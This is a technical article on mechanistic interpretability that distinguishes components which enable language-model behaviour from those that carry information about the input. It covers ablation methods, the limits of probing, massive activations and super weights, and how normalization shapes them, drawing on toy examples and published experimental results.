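# Components that enable model behavior without carrying information about it

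## How a part of a network can matter without carrying information

An enabling component is a part of a neural network that some behavior depends on, even though the part's output is nearly the same for every input. Deleting the part breaks the behavior, but replacing its output with a suitable fixed value does not, because the output was already nearly fixed. Language models contain several things that look like enabling components. A few activations are thousands of times larger than the typical one and occur at the same coordinates across texts, and the first token of a prompt often receives much of the model's attention regardless of what that token means.

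A carrying component's output varies across inputs, and the network uses that variation to produce the behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute, have a practical reason to distinguish carrying components from enabling ones. Their most common experiment, removing a component and measuring the damage, can give the same result for both.

### What a transformer is made of

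Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later block adds something to the stream, so its state after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write roughly as

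$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k).$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block in each layer. Feed-forward blocks are usually called MLPs, for "multi-layer perceptrons", in the literature. Deleting a block removes its term from the stream that every later block receives.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position available to it. The weights sum to one, and the head adds to the stream a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. This is how information gets from one token to another. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as $\max(0, z)$, and multiplies by another matrix. Normalization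 rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before it enters each block.

Here, a component is any part of a network whose output an experimenter can replace during a run. Components range from single activations to whole blocks, and include neurons, heads and directions in the residual stream.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behavior. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The researchers proposed 26 heads as the circuit for this task, then tested it by knocking out the other heads and checking how well the 26 still did the task.

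### Three ways to take a part out

To "knock out" a head, one has to put something in its place. The general name for this is ablation: replacing a component's output with something else to see what the model loses. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $A(x)$ for the value of a component on input $x$. Fix a set of inputs, the reference distribution, and let $m$ be the average of $A(x)$ over it. Then

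$$A(x) = m + d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is whatever is left over on a particular input. By construction $d(x)$ averages to zero. All the information that the component has about which input from the set the model is reading sits in $d(x)$, because $m$ is the same for every one of them.

Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0, so it removes both $m$ and $d(x)$. Mean ablation replaces $A(x)$ with $m$ and removes only $d(x)$. A swap takes a second input $x'$ and puts in $A(x') = m + d(x')$, which keeps the average and supplies the variation that belongs to a different input. (Papers also call this resample ablation or interchange, depending on how they choose the second input.)

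Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, tested GPT-2 small on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", for which its top prediction is "Yahoo". They replaced the output of the first feed-forward block at the last position with the same block's output on a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival. "Yahoo" fell to ninety-fifth place.

Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value to replace a component's output with, and that later parts of the network may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the single constant that harms the model's performance least.

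Both $m$ and $d(x)$ depend on the reference distribution, so "constant" means constant over a stated set of inputs, and the choice of set can change the result of an experiment. Every sentence in the Mary-and-John task repeats one of its two names, so a signal that means "some name occurs twice here" is constant over those sentences. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over them, the average would have kept that signal, and the heads they meant to switch off would have continued to supply it. They instead averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three different names, which removed the signal but kept the information about grammar.

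### A toy example

Suppose a signal $s$ is 0 or 2 with equal chance. A second component $c$ is always 3. A later unit adds the two, subtracts 3, and cuts off anything negative:

$$h = \max(0,\ s + c - 3).$$

The task is to tell whether $s$ is 2, and the network answers yes when $h$ is above 1. Without intervention, the network is always right, because $c$ cancels the 3, leaving $h$ equal to $s$.

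| Intervention | $h$ when $s=0$ | $h$ when $s=2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Set $s$ to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Set $c$ to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Fix $s$ at its mean, 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fix $c$ at its mean, 3 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Swap $s$ with a random input's | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 50% |
| Swap $c$ with a random input's | 0 | 2 | 100% |

If $s$ is set to zero, the unit computes $\max(0, 0 + 3 - 3)$, which is always 0. If $c$ is set to zero, it computes $\max(0, s - 3)$, which is also always 0 because $s - 3$ is either −3 or −1. In both cases the network answers "no" on every input and is right half the time, the same as chance.

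The two deletions produce the same $h$ on every input, so no measure of the output finer than accuracy, such as a probability or a margin between answers, could distinguish them. An experimenter who used only zero ablation would give $s$ and $c$ the same importance score and might well conclude that both represent the signal.

The other rows distinguish $c$ from $s$. For $c$, the mean is 3 and the varying part is zero, so mean ablation and swapping both replace 3 with 3. For $s$, the mean is 1 and the varying part is −1 or +1. Mean ablation removes the varying part and leaves $h$ fixed at 1. A random swap makes $h$ follow another input's signal, which matches the right one half the time. If the experimenter always picks a partner with the opposite signal, accuracy drops to 0%, which is stronger evidence than 50% that the network was using $s$ to choose its answer.

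So $c$ is an enabling component and $s$ is a carrying one. $c$ keeps the unit in the range where differences in $s$ affect its output. With the rule "yes when $h$ is above 1", any fixed value of $c$ above 2 and up to 4 gives perfect accuracy. One could also delete $c$ and change the unit's built-in −3 to 0. More generally, fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, as *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes.

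The example is simpler than a real network in two ways. First, $c$ is constant only because of the set of inputs. If the set also included inputs on which $c$ was 0, $c$ would vary, the network's answers would depend on that variation, and $c$ would be a carrying component that switches the unit on and off. Second, $s$ and $c$ are separate in the example. If a single component supplied their sum, 3 or 5, its mean would be 4 and its varying part −1 or +1. The unit would need both parts, and the whole component would count as carrying under the definitions, since no constant could replace it. This kind of mixture is probably common in attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks because they are such large pieces of a model.

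### The better-known converse

Interpretability researchers have worried for years about the opposite mistake, finding information in a network and assuming that the network uses it. They usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) traces this point to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and by two groups in 2021, Ravichander and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues.

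If the toy network also had a component $e$ that copied $s$ but fed into nothing, a probe on $e$ would recover the signal perfectly, but zeroing, averaging or swapping $e$ would change none of the answers. A probe on $c$ can do no better than chance, yet zeroing $c$ ruins the network's performance on the task.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found something close to $e$ in trained networks. They trained small transformers to take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to report that digit of $N$ written in base $B$. The textbook formula is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, and the networks got 99.83% of new cases right. At the token that holds $D$, probes could read off $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This does not by itself show that the network computes the quotient there and passes it on.

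Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with values from another problem. When the other problem differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the other problem's answer. The answer positions were getting the digit position from that token, and the quotient made no difference to them. (Some of these quantities were already quite readable before training, which is another reason not to make much of a probe's success.)

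The gap also appears in large language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true/false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On a different task, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that after a model gave a wrong answer, a probe on its last layer could still pick the right one from around fifty candidates 74% of the time.

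A part of a network can carry information that a probe fails to read, so not every unreadable part is an enabling one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count poorly. Yet when Huang and Chang moved one such patch's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Those activations vary, and the model uses the variation even though a simple probe reads it poorly.

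The standard way to avoid reading too much into a probe is to intervene on the network. In amnesic probing, for example, the researcher deletes the direction that the probe found and checks whether the behavior suffers. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, the procedure subtracts the activation's entire component along that direction. This is a zero ablation in the terms used above, because it removes the mean as well as the variation. If the network relied on the mean as a fixed offset, the behavior would suffer even if nothing downstream used the property that the probe was reading. Deletion is a decent guard against mistaking $e$ for $s$, but it doesn't help distinguish $c$ from $s$.

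### What a broken behavior shows

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active when a model learns to reason step by step. Zeroing those heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6, which they took as "strong causal evidence" that the heads form a critical part of the reasoning circuit. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3. They also zeroed heads from a circuit for answering trivia questions in the smaller model, and its score fell to 0 on AIME and on the other three tests they ran. It seems more likely that almost everything the smaller model does depends on the trivia heads than that those heads do the mathematics. Zeroing can't show whether the model depends on the information they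 carry or on a fixed amount they supply.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar pattern across five models and six tasks. With one of the paper's two methods for finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than zeroing another task's circuit. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, including a head that sends most of its attention to the first token. That head looks like an enabling component, though probably not all of the shared components are. The paper's conclusions held under mean ablation, which leaves fixed offsets in place.

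Mean ablation also disturbs the stream. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced blocks of an image classifier with their average output, then repeated the test with a disturbance of the same size but with its entries shuffled. In the smallest model, the two accuracy drops differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average, though ablating the blocks did little damage to begin with. In another classifier, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. The content of a block therefore does sometimes matter, but a drop in accuracy doesn't establish that without the shuffled comparison.

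A coding error can also make an ablation misleading. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to program "zero this head" that instead zeroes a slice of the block's output after the block has mixed all its heads.

Barez and colleagues give the usual definition, by which a circuit is necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior worse. Both $s$ and $c$ meet this definition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, says that heads found by this test are useful targets for further study, but that the test does not show why they matter.

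## Massive activations, large values that barely change with the input

The best-documented candidates for enabling components in language models are massive activations. These are single numbers in the residual stream, often fewer than ten among millions, that are thousands of times larger than a typical number around them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave them their name and a working definition. An activation $a$ in a layer's output $h$ is massive if

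$$|a| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad |a| \gtrsim 1000 \times \mathrm{median}(|h|).$$

In LLaMA2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer, with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the tenth largest is 46.

### Where they sit

Massive activations appear in very regular positions. In LLaMA2-7B, they are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of a token's vector. They occur on the first token of the text and on the first period or line break, so a text without a period or line break has two massive activations instead of four. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then fade. In LLaMA2-13B, they are in coordinates 2100 and 4743, from layer 4 onward, and only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on other punctuation and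 on words such as "and" and "of".

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that these tokens are convenient places to store a constant. Every later token can attend to the first one, and overwriting a period destroys less information than overwriting a noun would.

Massive activations are still common in newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent open models on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 of them met the definition. Of the four that didn't, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a peak of 7,968, but its median at that token was 13.9, so the ratio was only about 570. The other three, all from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, had no activation above 1,000. At the other extreme, Google's Gemma3-27B-it reached 696,320. (Values like that are a practical nuisance. A common 16-bit number format stops at about 65,500, and Gemma 3 models can overflow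 it.)

The cutoffs are conventions that fit small models badly. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that small models show the same pattern at lower values, and study the largest coordinate on the relevant token instead of applying a cutoff.

### How an early layer makes them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations from the layer where they appear to the layer where they are cancelled. One or two early blocks, nearly always feed-forward blocks, output enormous values at a few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 2. The values persist through later layers because the residual stream is a running sum. Later blocks also write to these coordinates, but the values they add are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the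 end of the model, in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, another feed-forward block cancels the massive activations by outputting roughly the same values with the opposite sign.

The feed-forward blocks in these models are a gated variant of the kind described earlier:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big).$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector after normalization, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU$(z)$ is a smooth function, close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to 0 when $z$ is large and negative. The block multiplies two linear functions of $h$, so its output can grow with the square of its input.

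Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that for the tokens that spike in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. If it does, output coordinate $k$ equals $h^\top S_k h$, where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix built from the block's weights. For the coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than all the others, which leaves

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2.$$

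The unit vector $s$ is the trigger direction. The output grows with the square of $h$'s projection onto $s$, so a token with ten times the projection gets a hundred times the output. For most tokens the projection is negligible. All the massive coordinates in a model share almost the same $s$, so they spike together, and the eigenvalues determine the ratios between them.

Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a text. An attention head at the first position can attend only to that token, so the attention block reduces to multiplying the token's vector by one fixed matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this multiplication pushes the vector toward $s$. They tried every item in the vocabulary as the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 produced massive activations, and across seven models the lowest rate was 98.4%. The exceptions were mostly characters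 from rare scripts, whose vectors had barely changed during training. Vocabulary items rarely produced massive activations when they appeared later in a text.

A fixed matrix doesn't by itself explain why such different tokens end up pointing in the same direction. The weights must have learned this. Periods and line breaks behave similarly because early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself. The pattern for first tokens doesn't hold in every model, as *House of Cards* (2024) found that some first tokens in Mistral-7B don't produce massive activations.

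Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that it roughly holds in only one. They propose that a single input coordinate triggers the spike. They fed five random tokens into LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured the input to the feed-forward block of layer 2. In coordinate 894, the first token had a value of 8.8, while the other four had values between −0.8 and 1.1. The first token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude.

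To test whether having the largest entry at coordinate 894 was enough to produce massive activations, they generated random input vectors that did not come from text and moved the largest entry to that coordinate. The block's output then contained massive activations. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none.

The output still grows quadratically in this version. Let $x$ be the value in coordinate 894. When $x$ is very large, the input to each hidden neuron's gate is also large, and its sign depends only on that neuron's weight for coordinate 894. SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero, so the output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where the vector $y^*$ depends only on the block's weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, $y^*$ comes almost entirely from one of the block's 8,192 hidden neurons, whose output weights, like the massive activations,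 have a few huge entries. The leading term depends on the token only through $x$, which largely explains why the result looks so similar for different tokens.

Normalization also helps create massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the normalization step in layer 7 enlarges the first token's vector much more than the others, just before the feed-forward block turns it into a massive activation.

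Gated blocks make the jump efficient, but large activations can develop without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that the largest activation reached 3,818 with gated blocks, 3,369 with an older ungated type, 688 with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block, and 637 with attention layers only. In the last two designs, the values built up gradually over many layers. Among released models, Chen and colleagues found a sudden jump in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, and slower growth with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

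### Setting them to zero and to their mean

None of this shows whether the model needs massive activations, or what for. To find out, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as usual. They then repeated the experiment, setting the activations to their average values, computed on 100 text samples from a public training corpus, instead of zero. They also tried both interventions at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B.

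The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
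| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four numbers in the 7B model reduces its score on this mix of tests to roughly what guessing would get, around 40%. Fixing the same numbers at their averages has no measurable effect.

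The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean $m$ of 2,556.8, and its varying part $d(x)$ has a standard deviation of 141.0. For the second largest, the mean is −1,507.0 and the standard deviation is 83.0. The two interventions show that the model works without $d(x)$ but not without $m$, as expected of an enabling component.

A standard deviation of 141 is small compared with the mean, but it is about 700 times the median activation, so mean ablation removes a lot of variation in absolute terms. The ablation does no harm, possibly because the two activations rise and fall together in a fixed ratio, as the account of their formation predicts. Normalization, which rescales the whole vector, would then cancel most of the change. Both activations vary by about 5.5% of their means, which is consistent with a fixed ratio.

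Sun, Chen and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance didn't drop. This is a weak control, since changing 0.2 to 0 barely alters a vector. The mean ablation is better evidence because it changes the same activations that ruined performance when zeroed. Zeroing them is probably so destructive for two reasons, which the next two sections cover. Without the huge values, normalization magnifies everything else in the token's vector. Later tokens also direct much of their attention to these positions.

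### Repeating the experiment in other models

Two closely related models are thin evidence for a general claim. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 models, one of which turned out to have no massive activations. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
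| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean is harmless in every row of the table. The effect of setting them to zero ranges from catastrophic to none. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the massive activations meet the size criterion, but zeroing them doesn't change perplexity, so they don't count as enabling components there.

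Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that separates the two cases. They noticed that zeroing tends to do more damage in models where the values jump early, stay flat and drop at the end, though Gemma-7B is an exception. The pattern may arise because they intervened at a single layer. If a model builds up its massive activations in several steps, as Falcon-2-11B does, later layers may restore much of what the intervention removed.

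Another caveat is that the results in the "set to mean" column are correct, but the architecture guarantees them for massive activations at the first position. Owen and colleagues ran these tests with a special beginning-of-text token in front of every text, which is how most of the models normally run. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later text can't affect the first position. Since the first token is always the same, every activation at that position, massive or not, is the same for every text, and replacing it with its mean changes nothing.

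Runs without the special beginning-of-text token are the informative ones, because the first token is then an ordinary word that differs from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues had tested their models this way. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.28 with no intervention, 22,145 with the massive activations set to zero and 7.29 with them set to their mean, so replacing them with a constant had almost no effect. Shi and colleagues also found that after layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-text token, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of spiking tokens in LLaMA2-7B differ from one another before layer 2's feed-forward block and are almost parallel after it.

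Replacing the massive activations with a constant works less well in the Gemma 3 models. Without the special token, Gemma-3-4B has a perplexity of 8.47, which rises to 266.79 when the activations are set to zero and to 9.00 when they are set to their mean. The mean prevents nearly all the damage but leaves perplexity about 6% too high. In Gemma-3-12B, perplexity rises from 14.35 to 15.87 with zero and to 14.91 with the mean, so the mean prevents only about two thirds of a fairly small loss. These models work less well without the special token (Gemma-3-12B's perplexity is 5.49 with it), and some constant other than the mean might do better. Still, how nearly constant the activations are depends on the model and on how it is run.

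### A constant value in a place that can move

For each model, Owen and colleagues averaged the massive activations on first tokens separately from those on later tokens, because their values differ greatly. They then located the massive activations in each test text and replaced each one with the average for its group. This fixed the size of the massive activations, but the model's processing of the text still determined which tokens had them.

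Which tokens have massive activations can depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, it depends on where the first period or line break falls. *House of Cards* gives an example in which adding a beginning-of-text token removes the massive activation from the first punctuation mark. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on other tokens, including "polished", "mass" and "cold".

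A later attention head could in principle use a spike to locate the end of the first sentence, and the mean ablation would leave that signal intact. Testing for this would require putting spikes on the wrong tokens, or removing them from the right ones while supplying the constant some other way. The concern doesn't apply to LLaMA2-13B, where the spikes are always on the first token and vary by only about 1%, so it is a clearer example of an enabling component than the 7B model.

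The effect of mean ablation depends on which tokens the mean is taken over. Coordinate 1415 of LLaMA2-7B is far from constant across all the tokens in a text, since it is enormous at one or two of them and close to zero at almost all the others. Its average over every token in a 4,096-token text, instead of only the tokens that spike, would be around 1. Writing that value into the first token would be practically the same as zeroing it, and would destroy the model's performance.

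Outside language models, massive activations can vary with the input. Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise over a series of time steps. According to *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, massive activations in these models occur on every spatial token, and their distribution shifts with the time step, which the model receives as input. These activations may well carry information about the time step.

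### Single weights that a model can't lose

A single weight can be as critical as a massive activation. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights makes the model produce gibberish. Perplexity rises by orders of magnitude, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, adds that deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, does only marginal harm, so size alone doesn't explain the effect.

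Critical weights give rise to rare, very large activations, so they seem to be part of the same phenomenon as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found abnormally large entries in the output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ of the blocks that create massive activations, in the rows for the coordinates that spike. Deleting such an entry should largely stop the spike from forming, so it should do similar damage to zeroing the spike itself. A weight is the same on every input, so it can't carry information about the input by itself. It can matter by passing on a signal that varies or by helping produce a constant, and these weights seem to do the latter.

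A weight like this is not easy to find in every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed critical weights in two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, but found other models in which deleting the largest weights had no effect. Mixture-of-experts models split each feed-forward block into many smaller "experts" and use only a few per token. In these models, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of experts that are disproportionately important, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes those experts as the source of the massive activations.

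### Growth during training

If massive activations supply a constant, it shouldn't matter much which coordinates hold them. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates on the relevant token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, these three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so until the end. A coordinate number like 1415 is thus set by chance early in a particular training run.

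The size of massive activations depends partly on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. McClendon and colleagues took a model near the peak of its activation sizes and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even though they held the learning rate constant. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling. Across a range of settings, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

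Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw something similar in their own training runs. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. This fits the idea that the model needs a sufficiently large constant, but that its exact value matters little.

Massive activations may also have a use during training that has little to do with any particular text. Training adjusts weights using gradients, and normalization shrinks the gradient at a token in proportion to the size of that token's vector. Since many later tokens attend to the first one, large gradients would otherwise accumulate there. McClendon and colleagues deleted large coordinates one at a time and found that the size of the gradient times the size of the vector stayed nearly the same, between 0.89 and 0.95, as this account predicts. The largest coordinate was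 only one of several contributors, and deleting it changed the size of the vector by about 5%. A finished model may depend on massive activations partly because its other weights were trained with them present.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations make a network harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. They also found massive activations outside transformers, in a simple network that classifies handwritten digits and in ResNet18, an image classifier.

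The argument concerns neurons that compute $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, which switch on or off where $w \cdot x + b$ crosses zero. If one entry $x_k$ is enormous and the neuron gives it a reasonable weight, the term $w_k x_k$ determines the sign of the sum, and a small change to the other entries can't flip it. This term plays a role similar to that of $c$ in the toy example, which kept a unit on the useful side of its threshold.

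Researchers tested the idea by zeroing the largest activations. In a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same under attack when no activations were zeroed. Only 2.0% did after the researchers zeroed the four largest activations, compared with 57.3% after they zeroed four random ones. The drop was smaller in a small vision model, from 39.8% to 21.9%.

However, zeroing also cut the Shakespeare model's ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, and a model that impaired may well give unstable answers for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. As in the LLaMA2 experiment, the random activations are a weak control because most of them are already small. Setting the four activations to their means would better test whether a constant is enough to provide the robustness.

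## Normalization and the scale set by fixed values

Deleting a massive activation changes every other number that the next block reads from the same vector, because of normalization. Most recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

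The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which the examples below leave out. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one and adds a learned offset at the end.

### What one large coordinate does to the rest

Take two tokens whose vectors have four coordinates, the first of them huge:

| Vector | After RMSNorm |
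|---|---|
| (2000, 1, −1, 0.5) | (2, 0.001, −0.001, 0.0005) |
| (1900, −3, 2, 1) | (2, −0.003, 0.002, 0.001) |
| (0, 1, −1, 0.5) | (0, 1.33, −1.33, 0.67) |
| (0, −3, 2, 1) | (0, −1.60, 1.07, 0.53) |

In the first row, 2000 accounts for almost all of the sum of squares, so RMSNorm divides everything by about 1,000. In the second row, it divides by about 950. Both results are close to (2, 0, 0, 0), so the next block receives nearly the same input for two tokens that differ in every coordinate.

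The last two rows show the same vectors with the large entry set to zero. The small entries now determine the scale, and their normalized values in the first vector are 1,333 times larger than before. The two normalized vectors were almost indistinguishable, but now they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.80). Zero ablation removes a constant and also injects token-specific numbers that later blocks rarely received at this position. Either change could cause the damage. Setting the large entry to 1950 in both vectors does neither, which is why mean ablation causes much less damage.

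The effect in LLaMA2-7B is similar. Its vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a normalized vector has length 64. The two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. At those values, normalization reduces them to about 55 and −32, and shrinks an ordinary activation of 0.2 to about 0.004.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the result as a sparse, nearly constant vector, and call massive activations "implicit parameters". The network computes these activations anew for each text, but after normalization they act roughly like a stored weight. The next section covers how later attention heads turn this vector into a constant target for attention.

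### Training with other kinds of normalization

Pre-norm, the standard arrangement, normalizes each block's input but not its output, so large values can build up in the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other arrangements on 100 billion tokens each. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output. A variant of sandwich normalization normalizes the attention input only for the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights. DynamicTanh replaces the division used in normalization with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others.

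| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that direct much of their attention to the first token. It barely moves under sandwich normalization and rises under DynamicTanh, while the largest activation falls by a factor of 7 to 40. (An ICML paper, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, gives a theoretical account of how normalization layers can remove massive activations and largely preserve the sinks.)

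None of the alternatives has worse perplexity than pre-norm. A trained pre-norm model may collapse without its massive activations, but a model trained differently does as well with far smaller values. The dependence is therefore a property of a particular set of trained weights, and predicting text doesn't require it.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that transformers use large values to rescale everything else, and that training suffers if they can't. Much of their evidence concerns "residual sinks", fixed coordinates that are large on most tokens, not only on the first one or two. In one of their models the residual sink is coordinate 304, and the learned weight that RMSNorm applies to it falls as low as 0.004, while most of the weights are near 1. The coordinate therefore counts at full size when RMSNorm computes the divisor,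 but the weight then removes nearly all of it from the output. This makes more sense if the coordinate serves to set a scale than if the model needs its content.

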